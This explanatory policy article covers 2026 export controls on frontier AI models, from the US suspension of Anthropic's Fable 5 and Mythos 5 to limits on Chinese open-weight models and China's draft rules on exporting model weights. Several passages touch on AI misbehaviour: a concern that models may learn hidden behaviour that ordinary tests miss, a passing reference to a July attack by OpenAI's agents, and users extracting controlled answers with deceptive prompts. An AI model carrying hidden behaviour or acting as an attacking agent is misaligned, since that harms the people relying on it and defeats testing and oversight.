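Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Anthropic already barred people in China from its products, but blocking by location would not have been enough because the letter also covered foreigners inside the US, such as a French student in Boston. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported,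 citing a person familiar with Anthropic, that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic objected that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It did not sue, and talks with officials followed. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and that Fable 5 stayed restricted. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure.

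Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Under its agreement with the government, Anthropic had added filters that block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to a less capable model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

### What was the controlled item?

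Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. It does not publish them, but Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on 16 June. The letters typically concern a few suspect buyers, whereas this one covered almost everyone outside the United States and millions of people inside it.

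The requirement was lawful only if Anthropic had an item that the EAR covered, using the model counted as exporting that item, and some provision let the department demand a licence for that export.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argued that the weights are the easiest item to fit into the rules, but they stay on the server when a customer asks a question. A control on the weights alone would have affected foreign employees who could open the files, but the public service could have continued. Lutnick did not rely on BIS's January 2025 entry for weights, which was still in the regulations but unenforced. He did not need to, because an is-informed letter can cover any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

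Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. American law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick did not identify one. The EAR's definition has contained the word "models" since at least 1996, long before anyone had AI models of this kind in mind.

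The government could also have claimed to control certain answers. If a model explains how to build a controlled piece of equipment, the explanation may itself be controlled technology, and the user certainly receives it. The choice between these items makes a large practical difference:

| Event in June 2026 | Only the weights are controlled | Using the model counts as exporting it | Only certain answers are controlled |
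|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer in Ottawa has Fable 5 draft a contract | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| An engineer in Ottawa gets controlled design details for a radar part | No licence | Licence | Depends on the part and the destination |
| A Canadian on a work visa opens the weight files at Anthropic's offices | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| An American in Chicago has Fable 5 draft a contract | No licence | No licence | No licence |

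The main sentence of Lutnick's letter required a licence to export or transfer the models but did not mention querying them. A company willing to risk penalties might have kept the service running and argued that this was neither an export nor a transfer. Anthropic took the letter to cover all access by foreigners, and Lutnick's next letter supports that interpretation. He wrote on 26 June that safeguards now allowed trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

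### Does answering a question release the model?

Inside the United States, a company makes a deemed export only if it "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, tests the June letter against BIS's explanation of that word. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives text, but never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. The essay therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release.

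For users abroad, the question is whether anything controlled has left the country. BIS's three cloud letters weigh against the government's position, as does the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let BIS regulate remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power.

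The government has a partial answer to both points. The cloud letters dealt with computing power and ordinary software, not with a model that might plan an attack. An agency may also change its interpretation if it explains why, but the Commerce Department gave no public explanation for its change. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

The government's best argument on this point is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A rival developer that asks Fable 5 enough questions can acquire some of its abilities without access to the weights. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and other foreign companies of doing this, so it would have struggled to dismiss the risk.

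The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that if this possibility does not amount to a release, the possibility of distillation should not either.

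This comparison is convincing for ordinary users but weaker for a company that has already collected millions of answers, because its access is no longer just theoretical. The government might therefore defend a limit on bulk use, or a ban on customers linked to rival developers. But distillation is not a good reason to block ordinary users, such as a lawyer in Ottawa drafting a contract.

Comparing weights to object code also raises a doubt about the control on Anthropic's foreign staff, which otherwise seems the best-founded part of the order. If a court accepted the comparison, letting a foreign employee open the files in California might not be a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review says access to weights probably does release technology, but no court has decided the matter.

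The essay also suggests that Fable 5 might have been exempt as published software because it was so widely available. That seems doubtful, since nobody outside Anthropic could get a copy, let alone pass one on. But if the government relied on this fact, it would have to argue, awkwardly, that foreign subscribers receive the model for the purposes of export even though no subscriber receives it for the purposes of publication.

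### Could the requirement cover every country?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This can justify some control over customers elsewhere, since a Chinese officer could open an account in Singapore. But it is hard to describe every use by every foreigner as a specific export of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, was testing the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick did not explain how its work might help Chinese or Russian intelligence, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

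The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, suits the government better. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person that a licence is required. It does not limit these controls to particular countries. But the same section calls for public notice and comment when the government identifies such technologies, and the government sent this order in a private letter on a Friday evening, with no chance for the public to comment.

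Both provisions also apply only to exports and similar transfers. Even if section 4817 lets the department control an item for every destination, Anthropic would need a licence to answer a question only if the answer exported something. The government's case therefore depends mainly on what counts as an export.

The administration might have had a stronger legal basis under other rules. BIS could have used 0Y521, its holding category for newly controlled items, to publish technical thresholds for every developer. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

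Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for stopping access first and arguing about the technical facts afterwards. Export law has long covered intangible technology, and this was the cautious course if officials feared that a model would give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities. That is a good reason for a government to have an emergency power over hosted models, but it does not show that Congress had granted one. Rozenshtein, who thought the order at least legally plausible, wanted Congress to write proper standards and a process for using such a power.

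### Answers that contain controlled information

Some of a model's answers could be exports even if using the model is not. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article written before the June order, makes this argument on behalf of the Law Reform Institute. The EAR and the ITAR, which governs military items, both define controlled information by what it helps people make or use, so a missile guidance design is controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

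The institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to trick them. Every model it tested gave information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so some may have been wrong.

The institute's article then concludes that the company running the model is the exporter of such an answer, because it decides who may use the model and which answers to block. A foreign user cannot be the exporter, because she receives the answer. In a 2009 letter, BIS said that a cloud provider was not the exporter when a foreign customer downloaded the results of a calculation. But that customer had supplied the calculation, whereas a developer's own model supplies the design. Civil penalties for export violations don't require intent, so a developer could be liable even if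 a user had used a deceptive prompt to get the answer.

Many of a model's answers only repeat what is on a public website, so the export rules exclude them as published information. The exclusion may not apply if the model combines scattered facts into a working design that nobody has published. Sending that design to one person in a private reply does not count as publishing it.

A developer would find these rules very hard to follow. The same radar design might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export if a South African receives it in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. An export lawyer can take hours to classify a design, while a chatbot replies within seconds to a user who may have lied about their location. Refusing every question about controlled subjects would rule out much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing. Just Security's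 article recommends stricter expectations for the most sensitive information and more flexible ones for the rest, taking into account what foreign models already provide.

The problem is easier to manage for Anthropic's own engineers. They may use versions without the public safeguards, but the company knows who they are and can log what they ask. Universities and defence contractors already handle controlled data under similar plans.

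This theory gives the government a sounder basis for control than the claim that every use is an export, but it covers much less. It could justify requiring a licence for particular answers to particular people. Rozenshtein argued that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. Anthropic disputed that they were. Lutnick's letter did not mention answers or specify which controlled items they might help someone make. Anthropic meanwhile changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. That information might let it exclude some foreigners without shutting everyone out, but its customers would have to give up more personal data.

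### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It asked a judge to set the order aside and said that it would seek an injunction while the case went on. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

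Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

Legion's case would have been difficult, whatever the order's weaknesses, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that the government had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

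Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The encryption cases of the 1990s also ended without a final answer, but Legion's case ended without any rulings. The department could therefore send another developer the same kind of letter, and that developer would have no precedent to rely on.

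### GPT-5.6 and the review that remained voluntary

On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted the trusted partners, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. According to Axios, OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

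Government review of models was still voluntary under the executive order, although CEPA, a policy institute, concluded that the controls on Anthropic had turned it into required oversight. In practice, developers had good reason to accept what officials suggested after watching a competitor lose its two best models in one evening. But cooperating did not guarantee that a developer would avoid controls. The government imposed them on Anthropic even though the company had shown it the model before release.

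In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress asked for an explanation and wrote that the action raised questions for American competitiveness and the AI industry as a whole (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### Did the order drive customers to open models?

The shutdown gave foreign governments and companies a concrete reason to doubt the reliability of American hosted models. A German hospital that pays its bills and breaks no rules could lose access to a model overnight because of a dispute in Washington. No contract with Anthropic would have prevented this, because the company had to obey the US government.

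Competitors took advantage of the order. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, promoting it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but nobody trains and tests a model like GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order can't have caused Z.ai to build it.

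Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of the traffic among its leading models in 2026. Most of this change must have come before the order, because the article appeared on 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown. The article does not compare usage immediately before and after the shutdown.

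Price and quality probably explain much of the growth, since the leading open models cost less to use and were usually only months behind the closed ones. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. A bank that contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic would not appear in the figures.

This traffic also does not show that customers have become independent of the United States. OpenRouter's users send their questions to somebody else's servers, even when they could download the model. If an American company owns those servers, the US government may still be able to stop the service. Only customers who have their own copy of the weights and machines to run it on can be sure of keeping access, and in June 2026 they had to accept a model less capable than Fable 5.

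## July to October 2026: whether the United States can restrict Chinese open models

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. The US government had no similar power over Moonshot, the Chinese developer that released Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable 5 became available again.

Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and posted its 2.8 trillion weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the files total about 1.56 terabytes. It also reports that independent evaluators placed K3 near Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, but that British and American government testers found it well behind the best American models at hacking. Anyone may download, run and fine-tune K3, but large consumer products must credit Moonshot, and companies that earn a lot by reselling access need a separate agreement.

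On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. According to ComplexDiscovery, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened to sanction Chinese firms that used distillation to steal intellectual property, or to put them on the Entity List. A Moonshot executive had denied distillation on 21 July and credited K3's gains to the model's design. Several researchers doubted that Moonshot had had enough time to distill Fable. Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days before K3 came out, three in June and fifteen in July. That was probably too short for Fable's answers to shape K3's main training, though they could have contributed to fine-tuning at the end.

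### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump on 22 July, urging him not to cut off American access to Chinese open models. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an industry letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, and it had 77 by 28 July. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

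The signatories asked the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to pay for shared datasets and tests. They wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies for unlawful distillation, with no general limits on the technique. Many of them had a financial interest in open models, including Nvidia, which sells chips used to run them.

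Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made an economic case against open weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he can't claim both that the most advanced models remain valuable and that free ones will eliminate the investment needed to build them. But these claims could both be true if a new model is worth a great deal to its users and its developer has only a few months to earn back the cost before a free rival catches up.

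Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access and competition, but rejected the claim that they reliably help defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

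Anthropic sells closed models that compete with K3, so it would gain from the first two measures. The case for equal testing doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital is dangerous whether it is open or closed. An essay in Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but opposes exempting them from requirements to reduce risk. Amodei's proposal is harder to apply to a foreign developer. If K3 had failed an American test, officials could have warned companies not to use it but could not have ordered Moonshot to keep the weights private.

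### The exemption of 4 August

At a closed meeting on 4 August, White House officials told leading American developers that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested under the voluntary review created by the June executive order, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering American companies' open models. Both accounts may be right, but the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

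The exemption probably changed little for Chinese models. Moonshot was unlikely to volunteer for an American review, and the government can test any published model without permission. The exemption matters more for an American developer that plans to publish weights, because officials lose their chance to test the model before release.

### The Entity List

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, notes that Zhipu (now Z.ai) is on the Entity List. Anyone can still download the company's newest model, and the report says that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

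A listing restricts what the company can obtain. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that suppliers need a licence to send it anything covered by the EAR, which BIS normally refuses. An American who downloads GLM-5.3 receives something from Z.ai and sends nothing controlled back. But she might need a licence to send the company an unpublished software fix or to type a controlled design into its hosted chatbot.

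Listing Moonshot could therefore make its next model harder to train, but K3 would stay available. Listing would also risk friction with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off for that reason.

### Bans on government purchase

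The government has more freedom as a customer. In an order made public on 20 October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* dates the order to 24 July, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower.

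The civilian order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Suppose a firm in Virginia fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights to sort grant applications for a civilian agency. The firm must stop using the software for that work, even though it runs on the firm's own server and sends nothing to China. Under standard contract clauses, the firm must also make reasonable enquiries, including about its subcontractors' products, and report what it finds within three business days (The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026)).

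Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, including its servers in China, its collection of account details and flaws in its iPhone app. These are not reasons to think the Virginia firm's private copy is dangerous. A better reason would be that a model may have learned hidden behaviour that ordinary tests can miss during its training. The House committees raise this concern, and it would apply equally to Chinese models that the order leaves out.

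Congress is considering wider bans. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, whether by fine-tuning, distillation, merging models or storing the weights less precisely to save memory.

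A contractor may struggle to comply with such a rule because a derived model need not carry the original's name. Developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Even a perfectly enforced purchase ban would not stop private companies or criminals from using K3.

### Commerce's powers over foreign technology

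A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information technology supplied by companies under the jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, including China. Unlike the Entity List, the order can be used against technology coming into the country.

In June 2024 the department used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It banned new sales and, from that September, updates for existing customers. The department did not penalise people who kept using their copies, but the ban still worked because antivirus software soon loses its value without updates. K3 keeps running without updates, so a similar ban would not stop Americans from using weights they had downloaded. Commerce could end Moonshot's hosted service to Americans in much the same way, but to stop them from running the weights it would have to forbid their use and identify the users.

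The department has also treated open software more leniently. Its 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian software in cars did not cover open-source code unless a company had modified it for its own products and kept the changes private.

### Emergency powers and informational materials

The 2019 order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat freeze a foreign company's property and ban dealings with it. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop American firms from paying for its hosted service or signing the agreement its licence requires of large resellers. Hugging Face might have to close Moonshot's account.

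However, the Act does not let the president regulate, even indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. The law's examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok partly because the app carried such materials between its users.

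No one has settled whether model weights qualify for the exemption. They are a published digital file, and the exemption's list of examples is not exhaustive. But every example is something people read, watch, hear or look at, or a medium that carries such things, whereas people download K3 to perform tasks. The Treasury reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist in full at the time of the transaction. On that reading, K3's published weights would have a stronger claim to the exemption than its hosted service, which generates each answer only after the customer asks.

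Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, as it did in 2024 to force TikTok's sale or closure. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025 because it accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. That concern would do little to justify restricting a model that runs on an American company's own server.

### The right to receive foreign publications

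Any such law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold foreign mail that officials considered communist propaganda and deliver it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American pamphleteer, sued after the Post Office detained his copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck the law down because having to ask the government for such mail would deter readers, especially those with something to lose, such as schoolteachers. The decision rested on the American reader's rights, so the Court did not have to decide whether a publisher in China had any.

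A rule that made an engineer register with the Commerce Department before downloading K3 would resemble the postcard system. She could argue that she wants to study how the model represents Chinese politics, and that the government shouldn't keep a list of people who do. The government would answer that a model can write a working attack, while a magazine can only persuade its readers. The appeals courts that protected encryption code left room for regulation based on what code does, so this argument might justify restricting one model with proven dangerous abilities. It would be a weaker defence of a rule covering every Chinese model, including those that only translate or summarise.

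The table supposes that the government turned each tool on Moonshot alone.

| Event | Entity List | Purchase ban | Commerce technology order | Emergency sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot orders American chips | BIS normally refuses a licence | No effect | No effect | Sale forbidden |
| An American shop pays for Moonshot's hosted K3 | Usually allowed | Allowed | Commerce could forbid it | Probably forbidden |
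| An American bank runs a downloaded copy | Allowed | Allowed | Commerce could try to forbid it | Depends on the exemption |
| A contractor uses a fine-tuned K3 on federal work | Allowed | Forbidden if the ban covers derived models | Commerce could try to forbid it | Depends on the exemption |
| A criminal abroad runs a private copy | No practical effect | No effect | No effect | No practical effect |

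### Where controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work, though only at the right chokepoints.

Training looks like the best stage at which to restrict Chinese open models, because a large model needs thousands of advanced chips before it can be published. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted the use of such chips through foreign data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might not appear until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. These are forecasts, and delayed models would still be published, but a delay of several months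 gives defenders more time to fix their software.

Developers who distil American models also need a steady supply of answers from them. In October, according to Zhou, Anthropic said that new defences had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these figures. Anthropic also warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other providers took similar measures.

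The United States could also restrict K3 through the cloud companies that run it. K3's files don't fit in the roughly 1.1 terabytes of memory on a standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, so most people will use a copy on somebody else's machines. An American cloud company that runs K3 can identify its customers and cut them off. This control would not reach providers in other countries, and it would not work at all for the smaller Qwen models, which run on a laptop.

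### Hosting sites

Officials could also act against the websites that store the files. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, belongs to Microsoft and has to follow American sanctions. In July 2019 it blocked users in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Crimea from private projects and paid services, but left public projects open to them. It restored full service to Iranians in January 2021, after the Treasury gave it a licence. These restrictions limited who could use an American website, whereas a host would have to remove K3 itself to keep it from Americans.

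Something similar happened in August 2022, when the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. GitHub removed the code and suspended some of the program's developers, but other people posted copies. The Treasury explained in September that Americans could lawfully copy and publish the code, and GitHub put it back. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the parts of Tornado Cash that ran automatically, and that nobody could change or control, were not property the Treasury could block. Moonshot cannot control other people's copies of K3 either, but it still claims rights under its licence, and the Treasury could argue that this makes the two cases different.

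Hugging Face is an American company, so the government could easily enforce a valid order for it to remove K3. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of its downloads over the past year, according to Just Security. It signed the letter against premature restrictions, and it used a Chinese model to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents. On 3 September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia gains when more people run open models on its chips, but it also needs Commerce Department licences for many of its exports, which officials could use to get a file removed without a formal order.

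Removing K3 would stop casual downloads and break any software that fetches the model automatically. The host could recognise exact copies by their hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and block reposts. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and a fine-tuned version may also have a new name. People could still get K3 from ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, or from one another over BitTorrent, as they did with Meta's leaked LLaMA in 2023. A takedown would be most useful in the first hours after publication, before many people had finished copying 1.56 terabytes. Officials would have to know by then that the model was dangerous, which would require testing it earlier as a hosted service, as they did with K3.

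### Federal action since October

By mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, Zhou reported. The full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had reached only the committee stage (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 23 November the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List over alleged chip diversion, not distillation. Alibaba denies the allegation (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*).

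The House committees published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month inquiry. Airbnb told them it used Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support, and Anysphere had built the main model of its Cursor programming tool on one of Moonshot's. The chairmen compared these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main recommendations as banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. None of these measures would prevent Airbnb from using Qwen in customer support.

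The chairmen also warned American companies that their supply of Chinese models might not last. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

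## October 2026: China's draft export rules for model weights

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and its Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed export limits on the weights of the largest and most capable models. The Chinese government can intervene before a Chinese developer publishes a model or sends a copy abroad, whereas American officials could do little about Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published it.

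The limits would go into the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. A company may not send a prohibited technology abroad, and it needs a licence for a restricted one. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that recent additions to the catalogue mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials. But the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold to an American company.

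The announcement covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six AI technologies that the ministries would prohibit and 17 that they would restrict.

### The draft list and the registration duty

The list is still a draft. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's guide, described it as a proposal on 20 November. Until a final version takes effect, a company does not need a licence merely because its model meets the draft's tests, although the existing catalogue still applies.

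Since 16 October, companies have had to register any export of technology on the draft list in the Commerce Ministry's online system before going ahead. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the details they must enter include the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The duty also covers exports begun but not finished by that date. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The register shows officials what is leaving the country but, unlike a licence requirement, does not let them refuse an export. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register, and thinks Beijing wants the data before it decides what to license.

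A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or lets a foreign owner take control of such technology. The ministry can add other cases by notice. None of the three named cases clearly describes posting weights for anyone to download. But the registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release, according to ChinaTalk.

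On 22 October a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The process had taken six days at most. That is a good sign for well-known companies, but the report comes from state media and does not show how officials would treat a model that worried them.

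### Size, computing and rank

The draft would restrict exports of the "core technology" of certain large models. This includes the weights, source code, the model's design, important checkpoints (copies saved during training) and methods for training the model or running it faster. A company could therefore need a licence to send training code to a foreign partner, even if it kept the weights in China.

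A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the abandoned American control.
- It has at least two trillion weights, which the draft calls parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far above the size threshold, but it probably falls well short of the computing threshold. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, reported that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations and that the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that.

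These two tests give different answers because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion weights, with 95 billion active at a time. By the usual estimate of 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of active weights and D the number of training tokens, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. That is nearly twelve times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, so a test based on computing alone would miss such models. If all 2.4 trillion weights were active, about seven trillion tokens would be enough.

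ChinaTalk lists only four Chinese models with two trillion weights or more: K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen. But Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion, and ByteDance is training one that may have ten trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Воробьева (2026) in *ByteDance разработает ИИ-модель с 10 трлн параметров*. Developers choose how many weights a model has, so they could also stay just below two trillion.

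The ranking test might still cover a model that did so. It refers to public rankings by mainstream Chinese and foreign testers and by large industrial platforms, without naming any. A model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree, and counting worldwide use could bring in popular but fairly weak models. A cheap model that ranked eighth by number of requests might need a licence, while a more capable one that ranked twelfth on every measure might not. Because the rank counts at the time of export, a company could sign a contract to deliver a model that needed no licence, then find that it needed one after a good test result.

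### Models trained on sensitive Chinese data

The draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data", which Chinese law protects most strictly, if companies offer those models as services. Exporting models trained on "important data", which already needs a government security assessment before export, would require a licence.

These tests could apply even if the training data never left China. In an example from Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a company trains a model on important data in China and delivers only the weights to a foreign customer. The company might still need permission to export what the model learned from that data.

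The draft exempts a model if the public can lawfully obtain the important data anyway. It also exempts a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of what the developer used and three further conditions are met: the data did not substantially improve the ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

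Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens, some of them from unpublished geological surveys that officials have classed as important data. If the share is measured in tokens, the exception allows 20 billion tokens of such data, or about 150,000 books' worth. The percentage is therefore generous for a large model, and the other conditions matter more. It will be hard to prove that a model meets the condition on reproducing data once customers have the weights, as with the EDPB's test for anonymous models.

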